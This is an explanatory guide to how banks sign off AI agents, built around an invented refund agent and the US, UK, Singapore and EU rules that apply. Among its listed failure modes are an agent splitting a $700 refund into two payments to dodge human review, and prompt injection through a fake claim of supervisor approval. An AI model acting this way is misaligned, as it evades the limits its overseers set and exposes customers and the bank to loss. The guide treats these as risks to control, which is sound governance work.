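# Internal risk and compliance sign-off for AI agents: evidence, guardrails, monitoring and escalation

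## What an internal sign-off for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Before a company deploys an agent, someone has to decide whether the company can bear the harm the agent might do even with every safeguard working. An internal sign-off records that decision. In it, named people with the authority to refuse agree that the agent may go live within stated limits. These people come from the business unit that wants the agent and from the functions that review it beforehand, usually risk, compliance, security and legal.

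Large companies now face this decision often. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, found that 40 percent of survey respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. Governance seems to lag behind. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders for its January 2026 report *State of AI in the Enterprise*, and only 21 percent said their organization had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of maturity are real-time monitoring, a full record of the agent's actions, and clear boundaries between what an agent may decide alone and what needs a human.

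The two surveys used different samples, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how many agents are ungoverned, and Deloitte's other 79 percent probably include companies with few agents to govern. A survey of financial firms had less commercial interest behind it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), which had UK government support and partners such as the International Monetary Fund, found that 52 percent of financial firms had adopted agentic AI, but more than half of those adopters were still running pilots. These numbers also depend on what respondents count as an agent. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking adoption claims "with a pinch of salt" because no clear definition exists.

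### What the company is approving

Defining an AI agent as a list of parts is useful for a sign-off because reviewers can examine each part. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives such a list. The model, usually a large language model, interprets requests and plans the work. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and constraints. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools let the agent read a database, send a message or make a payment. Controls and logs cover all of these parts, and the controls include permissions, which determine what the agent can see, use or change.

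The same spending limit can be set as an instruction or as a permission. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "Never pay more than $500". With a permission, the payment system rejects any larger payment from the agent, whatever the model does. For this reason IMDA prefers access controls to prompts wherever a company can use them.

IMDA also separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. Some systems have only one of these. A program that refunds every disputed charge under $20 is ordinary automation because it moves money by a fixed rule. A chatbot that explains the refund policy also falls outside the definition because, although it chooses its words, it has no tool that changes anything. The chatbot would become an agent if it had a payment tool and could decide who deserves a refund.

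That step changes what reviewers have to approve. When a system only answers, a person can usually catch its mistakes before they have consequences. IMDA describes a system at Bank of Singapore, a private bank, that reads customers' financial documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Human reviewers validate the memo, and the system makes no decision about the customer. If a reviewer notices an error in the draft, the only loss is some of the reviewer's time. An agent with a payment tool, however, acts before anyone has read its reasoning. The difference is one of degree, since answers can also do damage, for instance when a customer relies on a false one. Besides an agent's accuracy, reviewers need to know which systems it can reach, whether its actions can be undone, and how many it can take before a person notices a fault. IMDA adds that an error in one step can carry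 into later steps and grow.

An agent can also cause trouble without malfunctioning, by taking an unexpected action in pursuit of the goal the bank gave it (Galletti, 2026, *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*). Such actions are hard to spot in real time, and the problems can compound while the agent keeps working.

### An example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a retail bank uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent handles 2,000 customer requests a day and pays refunds averaging $40. It can pay up to $500 without a human, but must pass larger cases to a member of staff. Customer service is a common use of agents in banking. In a survey by Capgemini, an IT services company, reported by Banking Dive, 75 percent of banks named it as a use of agents, more than named any other.

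The agent runs on a language model from an outside supplier. Its five tools let it look up a customer's account and transactions, search the bank's refund policy, pay a refund, email the customer, and hand a case to staff with a note. Its memory holds the notes from each customer's earlier cases. If every request ended in an average refund, the agent would pay out $80,000 a day. A fault that made it pay the full $500 on every request would raise that to $1 million, without any single payment exceeding its limit.

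IMDA lists five kinds of harmful outcome, and the refund agent could produce all of them:

- An erroneous action: it refunds the same charge twice.
- An unauthorized action: a customer is owed $700, and the agent pays two refunds of $350 instead of passing the case to staff.
- A biased action: it treats fluent, confident complaints more generously than clumsy ones about the same charge.
- A data breach: it emails one customer's transactions to another.
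- Disruption to a connected system: it retries a failed payment thousands of times and slows the payment system for everyone.

The split refund is a failure even though the customer promptly gets the right amount and each payment is within the limit. The bank wanted a person to look at every refund above $500, and nobody did. A test that checked only whether customers received what the bank owed them would count this refund as a success.

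Attackers can also cause these outcomes through prompt injection, which means writing text that the model treats as a command. For example, a customer could write in a message that a supervisor has already approved the refund.

### Risk before and after controls

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Inherent risk is the risk before a company does anything about it. A control is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. Risk acceptance is when someone with the authority to do so decides to bear the residual risk.

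Suppose that without controls the refund agent would pay 2 percent of requests wrongly. That is 40 wrong refunds a day, or $1,600 at the average amount. The bank adds a check that compares each refund with the original transaction and catches three wrong refunds in four. Ten a day still get through, so the residual loss is $400 a day, or about $146,000 a year.

That number is right only if the check really catches three in four. If the check exists only in a design document, the residual risk equals the inherent risk. The number is also an average, so it does not show the $1 million day. A control can improve one figure without changing the other. For example, a cap on total payments per day would reduce the worst case but leave the $400 unchanged. Reviewers therefore need both an estimate of routine loss and an account of the worst plausible day.

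IMDA says some risk will always remain, and leaves each organization to decide whether that risk is tolerable. The bank could accept it, lower the $500 limit, add a control, or drop the project. If the bank accepts the risk, the record should give the amount, who accepted it, and how long the acceptance lasts. A later reader would learn almost nothing from "residual risk: low". The bank can agree to lose its own money, but it cannot excuse itself from legal duties or agree to a privacy breach on its customers' behalf.

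### How sign-off differs from a release, a validation, a certificate and an audit

Companies already make several decisions that resemble a sign-off, and it is tempting to let one of them stand in for it.

A sign-off covers a use of the agent within limits. It lasts through many software releases, until there is a material change, meaning one large enough to reopen the decision. Engineers may make a release decision every week, but that decision is about whether a particular version works well enough to install.

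Model validation is a technical judgment on whether a model is sound for its purpose, and it serves as evidence for a sign-off. It is familiar to banks, whose US regulators revised their guidance on it in 2026. Under the new guidance, as summarized in FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, validation should generally come before first use, and its rigor should match the model's complexity and importance. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. Even a thorough validation of the refund agent's model would not establish whether $500 is the right limit, or whether anyone is on duty to take the cases the agent hands over.

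In certification, an outside body attests that a product or organization meets a published standard. The certificate is the same for all of the supplier's customers, so a bank cannot rely on it alone to decide whether an agent should make payments.

An audit checks whether controls and procedures work, and auditors report their findings but don't make the decision. Internal auditors may well review how the bank signs off its agents, so if they also approved the refund agent, they would later be auditing their own judgment.

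The refund agent could pass its release tests, run on a validated model from a certified supplier, and still fail to get a sign-off because nobody staffs the queue of cases above $500 on Sundays. A pilot that pays real refunds to fifty customers is live use, so it also needs a sign-off, though a small one with tight limits.

In an internal sign-off for an AI agent, the limits set on the agent matter as much as the approval. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that besides assessing an agent's capabilities, banks have to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Organizations seem to set such limits in practice. None of the practitioners from 25 organizations interviewed for *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Their organizations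 mostly deployed agents where people could check the outcome and where errors were limited or reversible, though the sample is too small to show how common this is.

### Who answers for what

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, still often called by its older name, the three lines of defense. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the model and published a new version on July 8, 2026, in its *Statements of Position* (2026). The first line is management, which owns the risks and runs the controls. The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge management. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance. It reports functionally to the board so that it can raise problems without undue influence (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

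For an agent, the central person in the first line is the use-case owner, the business manager accountable for what the agent does. At the bank this is the head of customer service. The reviewing teams mostly belong to the second line. A typical division looks like this:

| Role | Answers for | A question about the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use-case owner | The agent's conduct and results, and the losses it causes | Is the service worth $146,000 a year in wrong refunds? |
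| Risk | Whether the estimate of residual risk is sound and within what the bank has agreed to bear | Does the estimate cover the $1 million day? |
| Compliance | Whether the agent's conduct fits regulation and the bank's own policies | Do customers with the same complaint get the same result? |
| Security | Whether an attacker could misuse the agent's access | Can text in a customer's message trigger a payment? |
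| Legal, including privacy | Contracts, liability and personal data | May the model supplier keep customers' messages? |
| Internal audit | Independent assurance that controls and the sign-off procedure work; it does not sign | Did the bank follow its own procedure? |

In practice, the first and second lines can overlap. *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks's critique of the new version, observes that information security designs and operates controls, which is first-line work, and also advises and challenges, which is second-line work. At the bank, the security engineer who set up the refund agent's permissions should not be the person who reviews them, though this separation is hard to arrange in a team of three, while a large team can do it easily.

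Marks also regards risk management as support for other people's decisions. On that view, a risk officer's signature on an approval looks out of place because it seems to move the risk from the business to the risk function. Stating what each signature means resolves most of this problem. The use-case owner signs to accept the residual risk, or escalates it to someone more senior if it exceeds the owner's authority. The risk officer signs to confirm that the assessment is sound and the risk is within the bank's limits, and can otherwise refuse. The IIA's definition gives the second line "challenge", which is weaker than a veto, so a company that wants its reviewing teams to be able to refuse must write that power into its own policy.

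It also matters when the reviewing teams get involved. Bain, a consultancy with an interest in selling new operating models, argues that teams whose only role is final approval tend to become defensive, because they see the project late and have little information to weigh its value against its risk. It recommends assigning a "risk partner" while the product team is still designing, and cites a bank that got fewer handoffs and faster delivery this way. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal, and someone who helped design the refund agent would find it hard to reject it. Having one risk specialist advise the team and another sign off can keep most of the benefit while avoiding this conflict.

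Unclear ownership of decisions is a common complaint about AI. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, in which 37 percent said that AI had confused who owns a decision. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services. In finance, regulators and firms also disagree about who is responsible. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38 percent of regulators place primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution, compared with 18 percent of firms. The firms' most common answer was to decide case by case. If a bank waits until after an incident to decide who is responsible, its regulator will probably have decided already.

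### The inventory and the named owner

Sign-off only works for agents listed in an inventory, a central register of every agent a company runs. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management, and recommends giving each agent a unique identity and using one system to issue and track identities and permissions. In Pogorelec's figures, 25 percent of companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions, which suggests that the worry is justified.

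The refund agent's entry would list its purpose, its owner, the model and version it runs on, its five tools with their permissions, the $500 limit, its risk tier (which determines how much scrutiny it gets), and the dates of its sign-off and next review. The entry is most useful when something goes wrong. If the model's supplier announces a fault, the bank can search the register for every agent that uses the model. If payments look strange at night, the person on duty can look up which agent is making them and whom to call.

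IMDA would allow a company to tie an agent's identity to a department. That is too loose for a sign-off, because a department cannot accept a risk or answer a call at night. The entry needs a person's name, and the name has to stay current. If the head of customer service leaves the bank, the refund agent keeps paying refunds under an acceptance from someone who no longer works there. A sensible rule is to give the successor a short, fixed period to read the record and accept the risk, and to suspend the agent if nobody does.

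## What regulators and laws ask of companies that deploy agents

A company may be required to appoint a named owner, keep an inventory and let its reviewers refuse an agent, depending on where it operates and what the agent does. It might also do these things purely to protect itself. The relevant texts differ widely in how binding they are, and summaries often blur the differences.

Binding law is a statute, regulation or regulator's rule that a company must obey or face fines, compensation claims or orders. The European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are binding. So are older rules on payments and the fair treatment of customers, which apply to a refund whether a clerk or an agent pays it. Supervisory guidance is a supervisor's account of how it reads the rules or what it considers good practice. Ignoring guidance isn't illegal, but the supervisor may hold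 it against the company. The texts on AI from US, UK and Singaporean financial regulators are guidance, although one of the American texts is addressed to examiners rather than banks. A voluntary framework is advice that no authority enforces, such as IMDA's framework for agentic AI.

A non-binding text can become binding on a particular company. For example, if the bank agrees in a contract with a business partner to follow IMDA's framework, the partner can hold it to that promise.

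### United States: model guidance that leaves agents out

From 2011 until April 2026, US banks based their approach to models on SR 11-7, joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered models such as those that predict whether a borrower will default. Its best-known idea was effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by objective, informed people who can get its faults corrected. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), effective challenge under the 2011 text depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

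The idea also applies to agents. A risk officer whose bonus depends on launching the refund agent has the wrong incentives. One who can't interpret the test results lacks competence, and one whom the head of customer service can ignore lacks influence.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps the principle of effective challenge but words it differently. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. Orrick points out that the text puts less weight on formal separation, because it ties the quality of a validation to the rigor of the review rather than to reporting lines. This helps small banks, where the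 same few people often build and check systems.

The new guidance is explicitly not enforceable. According to the OCC, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act when weak model risk management leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices, under a footnote that Orrick highlights. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion.

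The most important change for a sign-off is that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Suppose the bank adds a conventional statistical model to the refund agent to score each request for likely fraud. The guidance covers that model, but not the language model that reads the score and decides whether to pay. It doesn't cover the $500 limit either, because software that applies fixed rules doesn't count as a model. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers would check the fraud score but not the decision to pay.

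Orrick expects banks to rely on their general risk management and governance for the excluded systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade publication American Banker, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. By November the OCC had written a document of its own.

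### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, so even a simple refund agent counts as agentic super intelligence.

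The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what falls under each. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

- Purpose: what the agent may do. The bank would record that the agent pays refunds and never closes accounts, which data and systems it can reach, and when a case needs a person.
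- Risk: what happens if an action turns out to be wrong. An examiner might consider whether the bank can get a mistaken refund back, and how a wrongly refused one affects the customer.
- Control: what prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions. This covers human involvement as well as data, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity. The more tools the agent has, the more an attacker could do with it.
- Oversight: who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, which for this agent means both the $400 of routine daily losses and the $1 million day.
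- Resilience: how the bank detects, contains and recovers from a failure while its essential services continue. If the bank stops the agent at noon, somebody has to handle the rest of that day's 2,000 requests.
- Assurance: evidence that the controls still work, from testing, documentation, checks on suppliers and internal audit.

The framework's control pillar distinguishes a human-in-the-loop, who approves an action before it takes effect, from a human-on-the-loop, who watches the agent and has the authority and practical means to intervene. How much of either a bank needs may depend on an action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, and how many actions the agent takes.

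The OCC's general principle is that controls could become stronger as the possible consequences grow, and the framework includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers. Technical sophistication matters less than the possible consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

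The framework uses cautious wording throughout, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" strengthen. The OCC states that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, meaning how much of it they are willing to bear. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a refund paid twice is classed as an ordinary operational loss.

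### Will examiners ask the same questions anyway?

Many bankers will be skeptical of the disclaimer, because an examiner with a guide to sixteen components will probably ask about them, and a bank without answers will look unprepared. Morrison Foerster takes a milder view, that the framework creates no requirements but shows what examiners may consider.

The skeptics have some support from experience with SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that banks spent heavily on complying with. According to Orrick, both the industry and the OCC suggested that it had come to work more like a rulebook than the agencies intended, especially at small local banks. Guidance can become binding in practice without any change in its legal status, because a bank that fears criticism will treat a suggestion as an instruction.

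Banks now have less reason to fear criticism from examiners, however. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the OCC and the FDIC have adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement actions, which the agencies say will focus examiners on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. But the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring a similar response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

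The skeptics are therefore probably right about the questions, but they may overstate the consequences of a poor answer. Formal criticism looks unlikely if the refund agent works well but its paperwork is thin. It would be more likely if the agent had overpaid by $1 million and the bank couldn't explain how. The underlying law also still applies. Regulation E, for example, generally gives a US bank ten business days to investigate an error that a consumer reports in an electronic payment, or longer if the bank provisionally credits the money. If the refund agent misses such deadlines, an examiner can object without relying on an AI framework.

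Even so, banks have a practical reason to keep the records. Supervisory policy can change while an agent is in use, and a bank can't go back and record what the agent did last year.

### United Kingdom: existing duties apply

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, does not plan to write rules specifically for AI. The Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance that began in January 2026, supported this position. It found that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound" (quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May) and reported that firms wanted clarity about the existing rules. The two regimes that matter most for an agent, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, will stay unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

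The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime are both binding. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, support them in pursuing their financial objectives, and monitor the outcomes they get. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives are accountable for parts of the business, and the FCA can act against one who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

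A bank can break payment law even when its controls work as designed. A UK bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. If a customer reports an unauthorized payment of $700, the refund agent correctly passes the case to staff because the amount is above its $500 limit. If the case then waits in the queue for three days, the bank has missed the legal deadline.

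It isn't obvious which senior manager answers for an agent. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority have told Parliament that firms don't need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that in many firms the focus will fall on the executive in charge of operations, whose remit normally includes technology. At the bank, that executive would not be the head of customer service, who owns the refund agent. The sign-off should name both people and say what each is responsible for, or each may assume the other checked.

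In early 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the guidance was to cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers should have about harm caused through its use. On October 19 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a web page with examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It drew the examples from supervision, contact with industry, and its AI Lab, which includes a program for testing AI live.

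The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Latham advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to prove how they meet the FCA's expectations. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The refund agent is exposed to this risk because it runs on one outside supplier's model. If the supplier withdrew the model or changed how it behaves, the bank would need another way to pay refunds.

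Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. A partner at the law firm BCLP argues that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). If he is right, executives must still decide for themselves how much testing of an agent counts as "reasonable steps", which is close to what the Treasury Committee wanted the FCA to settle. Examples have an advantage over rules in a fast-changing field because the FCA can add to them without a long consultation, but a firm that resembles none of the examples learns little from them.

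Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement from the FCA, which has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. Law firms can benefit from such warnings. But it is hard to dispute Ropes & Gray's point that firms are still supervised even though there is no AI rulebook, and that they should be able to show how their governance works in practice.

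### The FCA on agents

The FCA addressed agents specifically on November 24, in a page called *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if a third party supplies the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

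This makes "the supplier tested it" a weak answer for the bank to give. A supplier can test how well its model follows instructions, but only the bank knows that its agent can pay $500 without human approval, and what happens when 2,000 customers complain on the same morning about the same faulty card terminal.

The page also covers customers who use their own AI agents. According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to work out how they will know that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get support if something goes wrong. If the bank has tested its refund agent only on messages that people wrote, the results are weak evidence of how it will respond when a customer's agent asks for $300. The customer's agent could send fifty versions of the same complaint and keep using whichever wording gets a refund.

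Technology companies may need the FCA's permission to operate. A business doesn't escape the need for authorization by calling itself a technology provider, according to Stan (2026) in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. A bank already has permission for its own payments, but its legal team should check what an outside supplier does on the bank's behalf and what the supplier offers customers directly.

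The FCA's texts leave the choice of controls largely to firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, gives examples of the controls the FCA is seeing in its work with several firms on cyber resilience: limiting what a model may do, having a person approve riskier actions, and restricting the model's access to sensitive systems and data. The firms also reported that human oversight remained critical even as AI automated more of the work.

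### Singapore: a supervisor's guidelines and a voluntary framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but how well an institution observes them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. This supervisory guidance therefore carries more weight for a bank than voluntary guidance does.

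The guidelines take effect in phases. The consultation draft of November 2025 proposed a single 12-month transition period, so compliance plans based on the draft need checking against the final text. The draft applied to all financial institutions and covered AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Under the draft, boards and senior management were responsible for overseeing AI risk, and institutions were expected to identify where they use AI, keep an inventory, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls from development through retirement.

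IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first published in January 2026, is voluntary and applies to any industry. A company that follows it can still be held liable for what its agent does. The framework has four dimensions.

The first is to assess and bound the risks at the start. A company chooses a suitable use for the agent and restricts its tools, data and freedom before building anything else. At this stage, the bank decides to give the refund agent five tools and a $500 limit.

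The second dimension is to make humans meaningfully accountable. IMDA wants companies to divide responsibilities clearly, including with suppliers, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve. These checkpoints can become a formality because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. An employee who approves every case above $500 within three seconds is following the procedure without protecting anyone.

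The third dimension is technical controls and processes: limits built into the system, tests before launch, a gradual rollout, and monitoring afterwards. The fourth is enabling end users to act responsibly. Customers should know when they are dealing with an agent and how to reach a person, and employees who work with it need training. Reviewers can easily overlook this last dimension during sign-off because they concentrate on the agent, but it matters because staff who no longer handle ordinary refunds may gradually lose the skill to judge difficult ones.

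A bank in Singapore can use IMDA's framework to help design the agent, but its compliance team should check the result against MAS's guidelines.

### European Union: duties that depend on the use

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance, and selecting job applicants. A deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system in its professional activity, has several duties for such a system. It must:

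- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

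Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial services law already imposes on them. Before first using AI to assess creditworthiness, a bank must also assess how this use could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must include who could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system, and what the bank will do if things go wrong. A company that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

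An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Many texts from 2026 still give August 2, 2026, as the start date. The delay does not cover the whole Act. Since August 2, 2026, for example, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

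The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because paying refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. Adding one tool could change that, even if the engineers see it as a small addition. If the bank lets the agent decide whether a customer who is waiting for a refund qualifies for a temporary overdraft, the agent starts to assess creditworthiness, which is on the list. The bank's duties also depend on whether it is the system's provider or only its deployer. A company that builds an agent around someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider of the resulting system. Providers of high-risk systems have much heavier duties than deployers, including technical documentation and a formal check of conformity before use.

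The GDPR already applies to the refund agent, whether or not the agent is high-risk, because the agent handles personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

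Most $40 refunds won't affect anyone significantly, but refusing money a customer is legally owed arguably has a legal effect whatever the amount, and $480 can be a large sum for a customer whose rent is due. The bank set its $500 limit to protect its own money, so large payments go to a person while small refusals go through without one. To protect customers, the bank would also need to let them have a human reconsider a refusal of any size.

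A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. If staff nearly always accept the refund agent's recommendation, a court could treat that recommendation as an automated decision too. The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards.

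Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In it, the company describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. An agent that reads customers' transactions, keeps records of their earlier cases and decides what they get probably needs one. If the risk would remain high despite the measures, the company cannot accept it alone, as it usually could with other risks, and must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The authority has up to eight weeks to advise and can extend this by six weeks.

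### What the texts have in common

A company that operates in several countries can build one sign-off around what these texts share, then add local duties and deadlines. The texts differ more on who is responsible than on what to control. UK rules hold individual executives responsible, while EU law mostly holds the company responsible. Entries in the same row of the table below can also differ in legal force, since the EU column describes binding duties and the US column lists matters that an examiner may consider.

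| Shared element | US examiner framework | United Kingdom | Singapore | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defined purpose | A record of what the agent may and may not do | An understanding of how much autonomy the agent has | Limits on tasks, tools and data from the start | Use of a high-risk system according to its instructions |
| Proportionate control | Stronger controls where failure would do more harm | Controls that manage the agent's risks in real time and under stress | Controls that follow from an assessment of the risk | Heaviest duties for high-risk uses |
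| Human oversight | Approval beforehand, or active watching with the means to intervene | Human approval for higher-risk actions, as firms describe their practice | Checkpoints where a person must approve | Trained overseers with authority; human intervention on request for many automated decisions |
| Monitoring | Average performance and rare, harmful events | Outcomes that customers actually get | Monitoring after a gradual rollout | Monitoring of high-risk systems, with suspension if a serious risk appears |
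| Records | Inventory, documentation and test results | Evidence of how governance works in practice | Inventory of AI uses, in MAS's draft | Logs for at least six months; impact assessments |
| Named accountable person | An accountable executive and a use-case owner | The senior manager for the area | Clearly divided responsibilities; board and senior management in MAS's draft | The company itself, with individuals assigned to oversee high-risk systems |

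## Risk tiers: how much scrutiny an agent needs

A bank that runs two hundred agents can't examine them all as closely as it examines the one that pays refunds, so it sorts them into risk tiers. An agent's risk tier depends mainly on the consequences of failure, and it determines how much evidence and control the agent needs. The examples here use three tiers: low, medium and high.

A company's tier rates a use of a model, whereas some other schemes rate the model itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), for example, discusses risk tiers for advanced AI models, which start from estimates of a model's capabilities before its training begins. The bank could use one model both to pay refunds and to draft internal memos, and the two uses would belong in different tiers. The OCC relies on the same distinction when it contrasts a simple payment agent with a sophisticated drafting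 model. It suggests considering the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight, and the "transfer of agency", which roughly means how much deciding and acting the bank has handed over.

An internal tier also differs from a legal category. *Tiering AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the software vendor Openlayer, calls regulatory tiers "a compliance floor, not a governance strategy". The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but it could still cost the bank $1 million in a day.

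### Seven factors, applied to the refund agent

Suppose the bank scores each factor from 1 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern).

The bank should score the size of the consequence using the $1 million it could lose on the agent's worst plausible day, because it has to survive that day. That loss scores a 2 for a bank that can absorb it and a 3 for a very small bank. A single wrong refund, which costs $40 on average, would score a 1. Consequences can also be non-financial. RiskTemplate's *AI Model Risk Tiering* (2026) reserves its top impact score for models that directly determine outcomes such as credit decisions, prices or what happens to money-laundering alerts. Models that only influence decisions about customers score one step lower.

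Reversibility means how fully and how quickly the bank can undo a mistake. It depends partly on how soon someone notices. The bank can probably recover a duplicate refund the same afternoon, but after a month the customer may have spent it. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed measuring how long it takes to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile erroneous actions. Reviewers could then base the score on measured times instead of opinion. The refund agent gets a 2, because the bank can recover most wrong payments but can't recall an email that shows one customer another's transactions.

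For autonomy, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps such as any payment, approves only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or merely observes. The refund agent gets a 3 for autonomy because its refunds average $40 and most go out without anyone's approval, even though its $500 limit seems to put it one level short of full autonomy.

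Breadth of permissions covers which systems an agent can reach and whether it can change anything in them. IMDA distinguishes tools that work only in a sandbox (an isolated environment) from those that reach internal or external systems. The broadest permission is control of a computer and browser, which lets an agent do whatever a person could do on that machine. The refund agent can move money and send email, but only through narrow tools, so it gets a 2.

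The agent scores 3 for data sensitivity because a list of card payments can show which clinic a customer attends or which political party they support.

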